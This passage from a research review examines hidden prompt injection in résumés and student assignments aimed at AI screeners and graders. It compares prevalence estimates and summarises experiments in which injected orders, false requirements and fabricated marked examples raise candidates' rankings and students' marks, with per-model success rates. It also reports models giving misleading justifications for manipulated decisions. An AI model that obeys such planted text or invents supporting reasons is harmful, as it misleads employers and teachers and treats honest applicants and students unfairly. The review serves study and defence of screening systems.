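The detector's known misses account for only part of the difference. The researchers ran a second detector on some of the Applicant Match résumés, and both detectors produced results for 62,029 of them. Among those, the main detector raised an estimated 110 false alarms and missed 41 real cases that the second one caught. If the same proportions hold across the whole collection, the rate is about 0.94%.

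To estimate how many cases both detectors missed, the researchers checked 100 of the 61,151 résumés that both had passed as clean and found no hidden text. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because nearly 3% of the passed résumés could still contain hidden text. At 3%, the detectors would have missed more than 1,800 cases, compared with about 720 known ones, and the overall rate in this group would be about 4%. Nothing in the study suggests that the rate is that high, but the check was too small to rule it out. If the researchers had checked 1,000 résumés and found nothing, the upper limit would have dropped to about 0.3%.

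The best estimate is therefore still about 1%. The true figure could be several times higher, or slightly lower, which contradicts the claim that the estimate is a lower bound. The estimate also assumes that the results of the manual checks, which covered only Applicant Match, apply to the older résumés.

The 1% is a share of résumés, and some of the applicants may not have known about the hidden text. Tianlong Chen, who co-wrote the study, told Kingery that some applicants may have used templates that already contained it. Max Leaming, who leads data science at the staffing firm ManpowerGroup, told Dodds that recruiters or résumé-sending services could be adding the text, and recruiters earn money when an application succeeds. The study did not measure whether the hidden text worked.

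### Who did it

The differences between groups were small, and some rest on very few cases. In both datasets, applicants with a master's degree had slightly higher rates than those with a bachelor's (1.26% against 1.07% in Applicant Match). Those with a PhD had the lowest rates, just under 0.6%, but these are based on seven flagged résumés in one dataset and five in the other. Rates were higher in Asia and Europe than in North America (1.29% and 1.23% against 1.01% in Applicant Match).

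Applicants with entry-level or executive job titles had above-average rates of hidden text, and managers had the lowest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that competition for first jobs and the high stakes of executive moves might explain this. Their figures for years of experience don't fit the first explanation well, since applicants with up to two years' experience had rates close to the average. In Applicant Match, applicants with 15 to 20 years' experience had the highest rate, 1.40%, based on 48 flagged résumés.

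Technology companies receive many résumés with hidden text mainly because so many people apply to them. The sector had the most flagged résumés in both datasets (279 and 180), but its rates of 1.26% and 1.04% were close to the average. Marketing and project management had higher rates in both datasets. Real estate and entertainment seemed to have even higher rates, but they had no more than 13 cases each.

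These group figures would not help an employer decide whose résumé to check. Even in the group with 15 to 20 years' experience, the detector flagged only 1.4% of résumés. Zhang and colleagues warn against using the figures to judge individual applicants.

### Why other figures are higher

Surveys and companies have published figures as high as 41%, which comes from Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025). In that press release, dated 19 November, the hiring-software company announced the results of a survey in four countries. ManpowerGroup's figures come from Leaming, who gave one to the New York Times and qualified it later in October 2025 in his interview with Dodds. hireEZ (2025) published another figure on 11 November, when it launched a product for detecting manipulated résumés.

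| Where the figure appears | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse | US job seekers who admit to using hidden text | 41% of 1,200 |
| The Star | Résumés with hidden text, among those ManpowerGroup scans with AI | about 10% |
| Dodds | Résumés with hidden text, among all those ManpowerGroup receives | probably a "single digit percentage" |
| hireEZ | Résumés with "hidden or misleading content" in internal tests | 3% to 5% |
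| The Star | Résumés containing a trick, among those Greenhouse reviewed in early 2025 | 1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Résumés with hidden text that seemed intended to influence screening | 1% |

The 41% figure and one of the 1% figures both come from Greenhouse, but they can't be compared directly because the 41% counts people who have used hidden text, perhaps only once, while the 1% counts résumés. For both to be correct, people who use hidden text would have to put it in only about one application in 40. That seems unlikely, because someone who has made such a résumé would probably send it more than once. A graduate interviewed by the New York Times sent about 60 applications without hidden prompts and then about 30 with them. If 41% of job seekers used hidden text at that rate, in a third of their applications, about 14% of résumés would contain it.

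The survey figure is probably too high. In a Harris Poll published by the staffing company Express Employment Professionals (2026), only 22% of job seekers admitted to listing skills they didn't have. Exaggerating skills takes no technical knowledge, so it would be odd if nearly twice as many people had hidden text in a file. The two surveys used different questions and samples, so the comparison is only a rough check. Some of Greenhouse's respondents may have thought the question covered ordinary tailoring, such as using a chatbot to work the advertisement's keywords into a résumé. Greenhouse's press release gives the sample sizes but not the wording of the question or how the company found its respondents.

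The survey and the files also show different patterns by industry. Paoli reports that in Greenhouse's survey the practice was most common in IT, at 65%, followed by banking and finance at 54%. In the hireEZ files, the rate in technology was close to average.

ManpowerGroup's 10% is harder to explain because it is also a count of files. According to The Star, it represents about 100,000 résumés a year, which implies that the company scans about a million a year with AI. Leaming told Dodds that the 10% applied to résumés scanned by a new AI system called Sophie, and that the overall share was lower. If the company uses Sophie only for particular jobs or clients, those applicants may differ from its applicants overall.

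ManpowerGroup may also be counting any hidden text, whatever its purpose. In the hireEZ study, about 2% of résumés contained text that looked hidden, but the detector flagged only about half of these as attempts to influence screening. A broader definition could therefore double the figure but not raise it tenfold. ManpowerGroup has not published its method, so the rest of the gap is unexplained.

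The gap between hireEZ's two figures is easier to understand. The 3% to 5% in its product announcement includes "misleading" content, which could cover much more than hidden text, and the company was selling a product to deal with the problem. The study isn't independent of hireEZ either, because it used the company's data and chief executive Steven Jiang co-wrote it. But the study's estimate is well below the one in the announcement, which suggests that commercial interest did not inflate it.

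A rate of about 1% is compatible with recruiters' frequent encounters with hidden text, because each job attracts many applicants. In Greenhouse's survey, 22% of hiring managers had caught applicants hiding prompts in résumés, and a recruiter at the software company Commercetools told the New York Times that she finds hidden text almost every week. The average job advertised through Greenhouse attracts around 254 applicants, according to Fortune (2026). If 1% of résumés contain hidden text, a job with that many applicants will receive two or three such résumés on average, and has about a 92% chance of receiving at least one. At a rate of 0.07%, hidden instructions would appear in applications for about one in six such jobs.

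## Hidden text in résumés: whether it changes who is shortlisted

In experiments, text added to a résumé can move a weak candidate from the bottom of a language model's ranking to the top. No published study appears to have followed such a résumé through a real employer's system to an interview, so the evidence on shortlisting comes almost entirely from simulations.

### Ten candidates for one job

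*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which two models, GPT-4o-mini (a small OpenAI model) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (an open model), ranked pools of ten synthetic résumés for one IT support job. Each model ranked each pool twice, first as written and then after the researchers had added a sentence to one résumé. The added sentence either praised the candidate ("descriptive" text) or told the model to place the candidate above everyone else ("instructive" text). Neither type mentioned a skill or qualification, so the experiment doesn't cover hidden claims about skills, which make up most real cases.

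In the first pools, every candidate had five years' experience, the minimum for the job. Baxi and colleagues ran 100 rounds of each test.

| Model | Added text | Average rank gain | Attempts that improved the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Descriptive | 4.16 | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Instructive | 4.09 | 85.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Descriptive | 0.64 | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Instructive | 2.36 | 59.7% |

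A gain of about 4.1 places is close to the maximum of 4.5. The average place in a pool of ten is 5.5, so a résumé that always came first would gain 4.5 places on average. The success rate can't exceed 90%, because a résumé that is already first can't rise. These results mean that DeepSeek-V3.2 put the injected résumé at or near the top in almost every round, and that injected praise worked as well as an injected order.

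GPT-4o-mini mostly ignored praise but followed instructions more than half the time. The average gain reported for praise, 0.64 places, is hard to reconcile with the 7.4% success rate, because the successful candidates must have risen by at least 8.6 places on average, and the maximum is nine. Either the model occasionally moved a candidate from last to first, or the published figures contain an error. The general pattern was the same when all ten candidates had ten years' experience.

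### How a weaker candidate displaces a stronger one

Baxi and colleagues then mixed five candidates who had ten years of experience with five who had five years, and again added text to one résumé at a time.

| Model | Added text | Gain, stronger candidates | Gain, weaker candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Descriptive | 1.46 | 3.04 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Instructive | 1.96 | 6.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Descriptive | 0.11 | −0.04 |
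| GPT-4o-mini | Instructive | 1.03 | 2.64 |

They conclude that injection is less effective on average when candidates differ in quality, but that it can "occasionally" lift a weaker candidate above a stronger one. This understates the effect on DeepSeek-V3.2 when the injected text was an order. Without injection, a model that ranks by experience puts the stronger candidates in places 1 to 5 and the weaker ones in places 6 to 10, for average places of 3 and 8. A stronger candidate can therefore gain at most 2 places on average, and a weaker one at most 7. The actual gains were 1.96 and 6.50. The stronger candidates gained less only because they had less room to rise, and a weaker candidate finished ahead of nearly all the stronger ones, who had twice the experience.

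A much smaller gain can also change who gets an interview. Suppose the employer interviews the top five candidates. If the candidate in sixth place injects text and rises one place, the stronger candidate in fifth loses the interview. The text only has to reverse one close comparison, even if it couldn't generally outweigh five years of experience. If the weaker candidate rises to first instead, the same person loses out, because the top four each drop a place and still get interviews.

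Again, some candidates rose much further than the average. When GPT-4o-mini did the ranking, orders raised weaker candidates by 2.64 places on average, but only 45.6% of them rose at all. Those who rose must therefore have climbed at least 5.8 places on average, which is enough to move a candidate from eighth place into the top three.

### Why the gain vanishes when many candidates inject

A ranking has only one first place, so candidates who inject text compete with each other. Suppose *k* of *N* equally good candidates inject, and the model puts all of them above the others in random order. They now share places 1 to *k*, with an average of (*k* + 1)/2, whereas their average before was (*N* + 1)/2. The average gain is

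$$\frac{N+1}{2} - \frac{k+1}{2} = \frac{N-k}{2}$$

If only one candidate in a pool of ten injects hidden text, that candidate gains 4.5 places. If five inject it, they gain an average of 2.5 places each, and if eight do, only 1. If all ten do, the average gain is zero however the model behaves, because nobody can rise unless somebody else falls.

Baxi and colleagues found an even steeper decline with DeepSeek-V3.2. Success rates approached zero once about 80% of the candidates injected hidden text. By this arithmetic, more than half of them should still have risen, so crowding can't fully explain the decline. The model may treat a sentence that appears in eight out of ten résumés as part of the form. In the mixed pools, gains also shrank as more candidates of the same quality injected text. These tests used 30 rounds each.

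Competition between applicants who use hidden text does not currently protect employers. If 1% of résumés contain hidden text, a pool of ten has about a 0.4% chance of including two or more such résumés, so an applicant who uses it will usually be the only one in the pool doing so.

The size of the gains may not carry over to real hiring. Baxi and colleagues gave the models plain text, so nothing was visually hidden and no file-reading software could drop the added sentence. A grading study by Wanjura and colleagues found GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, highly susceptible to hidden instructions that most frontier models resisted. Baxi and colleagues defined quality only by years of experience. All their résumés also shared a template, so the added sentence probably stood out more than it would among the more varied résumés of real applicants. They present their results as evidence of when ranking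 is vulnerable, and don't claim that the same gains would appear with other jobs or larger applicant pools.

### Orders, keywords and invented experience

*AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) presents a benchmark that covers more models and includes hidden skills. It uses 150 pairings of real LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements. The model had to call each candidate a strong match, a potential match or not a match, and an attack succeeded if the candidate rose by at least one category.

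The researchers tried four kinds of added text, which they hid with web formatting. One was an order to rate the candidate highly. The others were a list of keywords from the job advertisement, an invented job history, and a false notice that the employer had relaxed its requirements. These are the success rates without any defence:

| Model | Order | Keywords | Invented experience | False requirements |
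|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 12.6% | 6.6% | 40.0% | 97.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0% | 13.5% | 28.9% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% | 8.3% | 19.2% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 20.6% | 9.1% | 16.6% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 92.3% | 93.7% | 97.1% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.6% | 82.4% | 99.6% | 99.5% |

The benchmark also covers six other model settings. Excluding the two with minimal reasoning, success rates averaged 21% for orders, 12% for keywords, 30% for invented experience and 61% for false requirements.

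False requirements worked best, but the text also told the model to treat every applicant as a strong match, so the 61% reflects both a false fact and an instruction. The invented job histories came with a claim that the candidate met every requirement. Only the keywords come close to pure data injection, and they worked least well. A model that reads the whole résumé may give little credit for listed skills that the candidate's work history doesn't support.

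The two GPT-5 results with minimal reasoning need checking. A candidate can rise only from below the top category, so a success rate of 99.6% means that GPT-5 had rated almost nobody a strong match before the attack. Orders and keywords also worked almost equally well, which happened with few of the other models. Mu and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's safety training caused these results, but the original ratings may instead have been faulty or unusually harsh. The study doesn't describe rerunning the ratings without the injected text to check this. Without such a rerun, some of the keyword success rates of 7% or 8% could also be random variation.

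Mu and colleagues also asked three people with hiring experience to judge 61 of the pairings. All three chose the same category for only 20, and for 19 of these they judged the candidate unsuitable. Without an attack, the models rated 5.3% of these unsuitable candidates as potential or strong matches. With an attack, the share rose to 42.2%, averaged over all the models and types of text. This is the most direct evidence that added text can get a clearly unqualified person onto a shortlist, but it comes from 19 candidates and includes the doubtful GPT-5 results.

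The employer's choice of model could affect an applicant's chances more than most of these attacks. On 463 pairings without added text, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 19.9% of candidates and a small DeepSeek model accepted 80.3%.

Newer models are also vulnerable. In November 2026, Roy, Majumdar and Deb tested four recent open models in *Can AI Judge You?*, using synthetic résumés that contained instructions, such as a claim that a manager had already approved the candidate. Without protection, three of the four models frequently complied. They put the risk at about 96% in that condition and below 6% when the system separated the résumé from its own instructions, though one model kept complying under one method of separation.

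### False reasons for a false recommendation

A recruiter who doubts an AI's recommendation may read its explanation, but the explanation can also be misleading. Wirth (2026), in *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, a case study from the University of Mannheim, gave an AI recruitment assistant three synthetic CVs for a data science job. The best candidate had a doctorate in computational linguistics, and the second had a relevant master's degree. The third had a business degree and had worked only as a supermarket cashier. Wirth hid instructions in the third CV and compared two versions of Qwen 3 30B, a standard one and one that worked through its reasoning before answering.

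Both versions recommended the candidate with the doctorate when the CVs were clean, but the cashier when a simple hidden instruction was added. The standard version wrongly listed Python experience among his qualifications, which a recruiter could catch by checking his CV. The reasoning version gave reasons that are harder to check: he would fit in well because he was a native German speaker and the job was in Mannheim, and the best candidate's research was too narrow.

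Wirth then hid more complicated instructions that told the model to present specific weaknesses as strengths. The standard version of the model left out the least plausible claim, about the cashier's poor degree grade. The reasoning version included it, but also wrote that his basic database skills had been "reframed as" something better, which revealed the manipulation.

This study was very small, with one model family, one job and six recorded outputs. It can show that these failures happen but not how often, and no recruiter judged whether the letters were convincing. It doesn't show that reasoning makes a model easier to manipulate. In the benchmark by Mu and colleagues, reasoning usually made manipulation less successful. In a smaller Qwen model, for example, it cut the success rate of false requirements from 81.2% to 67.7%.

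Roy and colleagues found the same problem with explanations in a larger set of tests. They examined 93 cases where an attack, from a résumé or from someone inside the company, had reversed the model's decision. The model's justification in all 93 contained a new problem, such as stating that the candidate met a requirement when the résumé showed otherwise. They found only eight such problems among 2,098 cases where the decision stayed the same. A plausible explanation is therefore poor evidence that the recommendation is sound, and a reviewer has to compare it with the résumé as it appears on the page.

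### What happens inside a hiring product

The experiments gave the whole résumé to a language model, but according to Dartmouth's *The new arms race* (2025), most applicant tracking systems first extract text and fields and match them to the job's criteria. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this step may discard a hidden instruction but still count a hidden skill toward the match.

A hidden instruction can still work if the system later gives a model the full résumé. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) analyses a design in which software ranks résumés by their similarity to the job description. Hidden instructions can't influence that ranking, but they are a risk again if a model then summarises the top candidates for the recruiter.

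The order of effectiveness in the December benchmark may be reversed in older systems that count keywords. Hidden keywords did worst in the benchmark because every model read the full résumé. Fortune (2024) reported that they may work on some keyword-based systems, though not reliably.

A higher score also doesn't always put a candidate on the shortlist. In a separate test, Roy and colleagues added three preferred qualifications to synthetic résumés that already met every requirement for their jobs. Depending on the model, the average score rose for 64% to 100% of the 14 jobs. When they asked the same models only to shortlist or reject each candidate, the chance of being shortlisted rose for at most 29% of the jobs. Many of these candidates would probably have been shortlisted without the additions.

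Hidden text could matter more when it adds a required skill that the résumé lacks. For a software engineering job, removing the evidence of a required database skill lowered the candidate's score by between 4 and 20 points out of 100, so an applicant without the skill might gain about that much by mentioning it in hidden text. But the researchers wrote the skills into visible descriptions of past work, and a bare hidden list might add fewer points.

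Software companies and recruiters often say that hidden prompts don't work. Breezy HR, which sells recruitment software, claims that most systems strip out formatting and commands. But stripping the formatting still leaves the words for the model to read. Rumage (2025) points out in *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won’t Fool Hiring Algorithms* that recruiters can read them too if they look at the extracted version. According to Dartmouth, some systems garble the hidden text instead.

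Mike Peditto, a recruiter whom Rumage interviewed, said very few companies simply give résumés to ChatGPT and ask whether the candidate is good. That may be true, but employers that use other AI tools can also be vulnerable. Rumage also describes Ashby, a hiring system whose AI infers from a candidate's achievements whether they meet the recruiter's criteria. To do this, the AI has to read the applicant's own sentences, which could include an instruction to it. The article doesn't report a test of whether the AI would follow one. Daniel Chait, Greenhouse's chief executive, told The Independent that companies will "undoubtedly risk falling victim" if their résumé tools are badly programmed.

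There appears to be no published test of hidden text on a named commercial hiring product, and no documented case in which it changed an employer's decision. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) describes a screening benchmark, but the benchmark uses a simulated model, so it can't show how hidden text affects a commercial product or an employer's decision. An employer could test its own system by running synthetic applicants through a copy of it, without affecting anyone's application.

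### Stories of sudden interviews

Some applicants are convinced that hidden prompts got them interviews. The best-known is a graduate interviewed by the New York Times. She got one interview from 60 applications without hidden prompts, then six interviews and a job offer from 30 with them, according to Newser's *Frustrated Job Seekers Are Trying to Manipulate AI*.

Her result could be luck, because newspapers don't pick applicants at random. If the prompts had no effect and her seven interviews had fallen at random among the 90 applications, the chance that at least six would come from the last 30 is about 0.5%. That is unlikely for any one applicant, but if 1,000 people with similar records tried the technique and it did nothing, about five would see a change this large, and newspapers would be more likely to write about them than about the rest. She may also have applied for different jobs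 the second time, or at a better time of year.

Rumage mentions a Reddit user who got three interviews after three months without a reply. Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don't know about prompt injection yet, you need to* describes one who, after months of failure, got an interview within 24 hours and had two more scheduled that week. The accounts are similar enough that they may come from the same Reddit post. The lawyer who wrote the blog post says nobody knows whether the hidden text caused the interviews.

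Recruiters' confidence that the technique fails has a similar weakness, because they know only about the cases they catch. Peditto says that the recruiters he has talked to almost always reject candidates they catch hiding text, and that a recruiter who reads the résumé can overrule the AI. But if a skill listed in hidden text got someone shortlisted and nobody looked at the extracted text, the recruiter would not know that the technique had worked.

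## Grading of student work

Researchers have tested hidden instructions more thoroughly on AI graders than on résumé screeners. Two of the main studies, both from 2026, seem to contradict each other. One found that leading models largely resist such instructions, while the other found AI graders highly vulnerable to them. The studies tested different models, used different kinds of injected text and measured success differently.

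### Full-length papers at Wharton

Wanjura and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School had AI models grade 72 student papers and 72 professional research papers. The student papers covered English, biology, psychology and political science. The research papers were much longer and came from a list of 10,000 top papers on SSRN, an online archive. Each model gave 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five criteria, such as structure and use of evidence, for a total out of 10. The researchers designed the scoring to put most papers near the middle of the scale, so that scores could rise.

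Each model graded each of the 144 papers ten times as written and ten times in each of six altered versions, which contained a plain instruction to award full marks that varied in length and position. The researchers tested three frontier models, one in two settings, which gives 4 × 7 × 144 × 10 = 40,320 gradings and matches the study's figure of roughly 40,000. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, would add about 10,000 more. The study compares averages over many gradings, so random variation in the marks largely cancels out.

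Injected instructions raised the marks that the frontier models gave by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a mark out of ten. Claude Opus 4.5's marks barely changed and GPT-5.2's changed only slightly, but Gemini 3 Pro's rose by more than 10 points in some of the tests on long papers. GPT-4o mini's marks rose by nearly 20 points on average, enough to turn a 5 into a 7.

Wanjura and colleagues call the average effect on frontier models negligible for most grading purposes, but a few papers can have large jumps in score even when the average is small. Such jumps are unlikely with Claude, whose results were near zero, but possible with Gemini 3 Pro.

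The length and position of the instruction also mattered, and their effects differed between models. An auditor who tests only one version of the instruction could therefore pass a model that is vulnerable to another.

### Short answers at Michigan State

Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), at Michigan State University, report much higher success rates in *Important You should give me full credits!* They used 30 questions on artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science, with 100 real student responses to each. The longest responses were essays of 150 to 550 words. Five models marked the responses, mostly on scales from 0 to 3 or 0 to 4.

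The researchers assumed that a student submits once and knows neither the questions nor the marking scheme in advance, so the same injected text had to work on every question. They tried three kinds:

- instructions written by hand, which are the closest to Wharton's
- text that another language model refined by trial and error, with only the resulting marks as feedback
- fabricated examples of marked work, which imitate the examples that some operators put in a prompt to show the grader what standard to apply

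Across all the models, questions and kinds of text, the mark rose in 56.9% of trials. The results for hand-written instructions alone, averaged over the study's four sets of questions, differ enormously between models:

| Grader | Attack success rate | Average score improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | −1.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 60% | 21% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 43% |
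| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 61% |

The 100% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, means that it raised the mark of every answer. Full marks can't be raised, so either the model had not given any answer full marks at first or the researchers had left out the answers that got them.

The automatically refined text generally did worse than the hand-written instructions. Li, Filippov and colleagues think this is because a mark alone doesn't show why an attempt failed, so the refining model had little information for improving the text.

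Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted both kinds of manipulation, neither of which succeeded in more than 9% of trials on any set of questions. In three cases, all on school science questions, the manipulation lowered the average mark Claude gave by between 6% and 8% of the scale, a statistically significant drop.

But the fabricated examples raised the marks Claude gave in 20% to 72% of trials, depending on the questions. On three of the four question sets, the average gain was between 15% and 24% of the scale. Fabricated examples contain no orders to the grader, which may be why they misled a model that ignores orders in a student's answer. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge where a passage came from largely by how it sounds. The examples take up much more space than a short answer, so a strict length limit would make this manipulation harder.

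### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The two studies got similar results where they tested similar things. Simple instructions had almost no effect on Claude Opus 4.5 at Wharton or on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at Michigan State. Such instructions raised marks by nearly 20% of the scale for GPT-4o mini in one study and by 23% for its successor, GPT-5 mini, in the other. The studies appear to conflict mostly because their headline figures average over different things.

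Wharton's 2.6 points is an average for three companies' leading models and excludes GPT-4o mini. Michigan State's 56.9% gives equal weight to five models. None was the largest its developer offered, and two were small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone would average about 18%. A school that marks thousands of short answers may well choose a cheaper model, so the Michigan State selection isn't unrealistic, but the result is weak evidence about the most capable models.

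The studies also used different kinds of text. Wharton tested only simple instructions, and its researchers warn that more sophisticated attacks could have larger effects. That warning was justified at Michigan State, where fabricated examples account for nearly all of the successes against Claude.

Wording can matter a great deal, even among plain instructions. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* tested several versions on Gemini 3 Flash with the same set of research papers. The strongest almost completely controlled the result, while weaker ones had much smaller effects. A low average effect for one instruction therefore can't show that a model would resist another.

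The two headline figures also measure different things, since Wharton's is the average change in the mark and Michigan State's is the share of marks that rose at all. On the first two sets of questions, GPT-5 mini's marks rose in 28% and 29% of trials with the automatically refined text, but the average mark rose by only 1.4% and 3.0% of the scale. Many of those rises were probably random variation, offset by falls in the marks for other answers. Li, Filippov and colleagues repeated each grading five times but don't report how often marks rose between two gradings of the same clean answer, so the random rises can't be subtracted from the total. This matters less for the hand-written instructions, because random variation couldn't produce average gains of 20% to 60%.

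Length may also matter. An injected sentence makes up a larger share of a short answer than of a research paper, and one extra mark on a scale from 0 to 3 is a third of the range. But Gemini 3 Pro was more vulnerable on Wharton's longer papers, so longer work isn't always safer. Neither study varied length alone.

The Wharton result suggests that a simple hidden instruction in a full-length paper was unlikely to change the mark much if the grader was Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, but those models may not resist other kinds of manipulation. The Michigan State result shows that cheaper models often give higher marks when a short answer contains a simple instruction, and that a model that resists two kinds of text may not resist a third. The 57% success rate in that study doesn't predict how many students would succeed, since that depends on the grader, the text they use and any protection the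 school has added. Protective instructions and separate guard models reduced the study's success rates, but not to zero.

### Exam answers and school essays

Milani, Franzoni and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Is Fooled*, tested grading closer to the way a busy teacher might do it. They gave six public chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, 32 real exam answers from a business course at Hong Kong Baptist University, along with a marking scheme and a model answer. The exam was marked out of 12, with 4 needed to pass and 9 for the top grade. Some answers contained an instruction to award at least a pass or at least the top grade. A student could hide such an instruction by changing the colour of the text.

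When the chatbots marked one answer at a time, all six attempts succeeded. Requests for a pass raised the mark by an average of 1.4 to 2.3 points, depending on the chatbot, and requests for the top grade raised it by 3.8 to 5.6. The sample was small, and the researchers had adjusted the instructions in preliminary tests until the chatbots complied. A student who submits once to an unknown grader couldn't do that. Even so, this is a poor result for products that teachers can easily use.

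Marking the whole class in one session made the technique much less reliable. Requests for the top grade succeeded in only 9% to 63% of cases, and the average gain fell to between 0.4 and 2.0 points. Milani and colleagues write that marking in sequence amplifies the distortion, but their own figures show a smaller effect for the student who injects the text. One possible reason is that the chatbots were more generous when they marked answers together, which left less room for marks to rise. Four of the six passed everyone in the clean batch, including the weak students, so the researchers couldn't test whether hidden text would turn a fail into a pass.

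In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) studied essays from Estonia's national school-leaving trial exams, which don't count towards students' results. They added one instruction to 100 randomly chosen essays by 15- and 16-year-olds and had GPT-4.1 mark them against nine criteria, for a maximum of 27 points.

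All 100 marks rose by between 2 and 16 points, with an average rise of 6.43. GPT-4.1 had given the full set of clean essays an average of about 17.8, so if the 100 were typical, the instruction lifted their average to about 24. Random variation can't explain why every mark rose. But the researchers tested the instruction on only one model, with no protection in the prompt, and they describe this test as a small investigation rather than a systematic analysis. Their main finding was that the models' marks were often within the range of two human examiners' marks. That makes the vulnerability more worrying, because people usually adopt a grader for its accuracy on honest work.

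Some essay-scoring systems don't follow instructions, but they can still be fooled. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES*, a paper presented at an educational measurement conference, Ravindran and Choi (2025) tested a scoring system built on DeBERTa, an older kind of language model that developers train to turn an essay directly into a score. They found the system "highly susceptible" to essays that repeated their own text. A human marker would notice the repetition immediately, so the weakness matters most where nobody reads the essay.

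### Short-answer and program-code grading

*GradingAttack* (2026) compared two ways of manipulating models that mark short answers: instructions in ordinary language, and character strings optimised by computer against the grader. On one set of exam questions, the ordinary-language instructions succeeded in 98.9% of cases against Qwen2.5-14B and 61.7% against the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The optimised strings succeeded far less often, and were less effective against the larger model (3.5%) than the smaller one (10.8%).

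These rates aren't comparable with those from the Michigan State study. Li, Filippov and colleagues point out that the earlier study counted an attack as successful if it made the grading less accurate, whereas a student wants a higher mark. They also criticise it for assuming that the student could tailor the text to each question.

Several studies have tested AI systems that grade computer programs, where a student can address the grader in comments that don't affect how the program runs. In *How to Trick Your AI TA*, Sahoo, Majhi and colleagues (2025) used about 25,000 incorrect submissions from real courses to test more than twenty kinds of manipulation on six models. The most effective kind succeeded in about 88% of cases on average, ranging from 58.2% for Gemma 3, a small open model, to 97.5% for GPT-4.1 mini.

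The study counted an attack as successful if the mark was more than 15% above what the work deserved, which is stricter than counting any increase. But its formula compares the mark for work containing an injection with the deserved mark, not with the mark the same model gave that work without the injection. A grader that is too generous would therefore appear to have been manipulated.

The averages are also hard to interpret because the kinds of manipulation varied widely in their effects. Gemini 2.5 Flash overmarked programs by an average of 4.7 points out of 100 across all kinds, but by an average of nearly 65 for the most effective kind. Some attempts backfired, and one kind of persuasion left Llama 3.2's marks about 24 points below what the programs deserved. A student who picked a method at random would probably gain little, but the most effective methods could get a failing program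 a good mark.

*The Compliance Paradox* (2026), another study of code grading, found that models certified fundamentally broken programs as correct. It attributes this to excessive obedience rather than weak reasoning. Code graders have an advantage over essay graders because a teacher can run the program. Sahoo and colleagues gave 60 of 100 marks for correct results, which ordinary software tests can check without reading the comments.

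Google's Gemini models tended to be among the most vulnerable in these studies. They were the most vulnerable of the frontier models tested at Wharton and of the six chatbots tested by Milani and colleagues. At Michigan State, only Llama was more vulnerable to hand-written instructions. Gemini also had the highest average overmarking in the code-grading study by Sahoo and colleagues, just ahead of GPT-4.1 mini. The four studies used three different versions of Gemini, and the pattern may not hold for newer ones.

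### What a teacher would notice

A model that resists an injected instruction usually doesn't mention it. In the Wharton study, the frontier models referred to the injection in only 1.4% of trials. Claude Opus 4.5, whose marks barely changed, mentioned it in 0.1%, while Gemini 3 Pro, whose marks changed most, did so in nearly 3%. GPT-4o mini never mentioned it. One of the two instructions asked the model not to mention it, which may partly explain the low rate, but mentions were also rare with the other instruction.

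The grader's comments therefore almost never reveal a failed attempt. If ten students in a class hid instructions in their essays and the model resisted all of them, a 1.4% chance of each attempt being revealed would mean only about a 13% chance that any comment revealed one. A school that has never seen such a comment can't conclude that its students aren't hiding instructions.

Successful manipulation can be easier to see. Li, Filippov and colleagues noticed that when an attack worked, the grader's reasoning often openly mentioned a changed instruction. They add that grading systems usually return only the mark, in which case neither the student nor the teacher would see the reasoning.

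Some comments also contradict the mark. In the Hong Kong exam test, DeepSeek gave a failing answer 9 out of 12, which counted as the top grade, but described its analysis as "critically underdeveloped". A teacher who read that comment would probably look again. Copilot's comment on the same answer was more convincing. Copilot had originally given the answer a 3 for incomplete analysis and poor structure, but with the hidden text it gave a 9 and wrote that the answer covered the main points. Every Copilot mark that Milani and colleagues print was the lowest that satisfied the hidden request.

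Karjus and colleagues think a human in the process would probably catch an injection, but that depends on whether the person reads the essay. Someone who does can see that it doesn't deserve the mark, even without seeing the hidden text, while someone who reads only the marks and comments may see nothing wrong. Milani and colleagues expect teachers to check less as the comments become more plausible and they have more scripts to mark.

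### Students who have tried it

The best-documented case comes from an introductory course on generative AI at National Taiwan University. In spring 2024, 1,028 students took the course, and a version of GPT-4 marked six of the ten assignments. The teaching staff hadn't banned attempts to manipulate the grader, because they considered this weakness worth learning about. *Large Language Model as an Assignment Evaluator* (Chiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that 47% of the 838 students who agreed to share their survey responses said they had tried to manipulate it.

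The marks counted, even for manipulated submissions. The staff later had GPT-4 check the submissions for one assignment, and it identified about 44% as manipulation attempts, the same share as students reported for that assignment. The staff left the marks unchanged because they had not told students about this check in advance. Unlike the evidence on hiring, this case therefore includes real submissions whose manipulation affected the final result.

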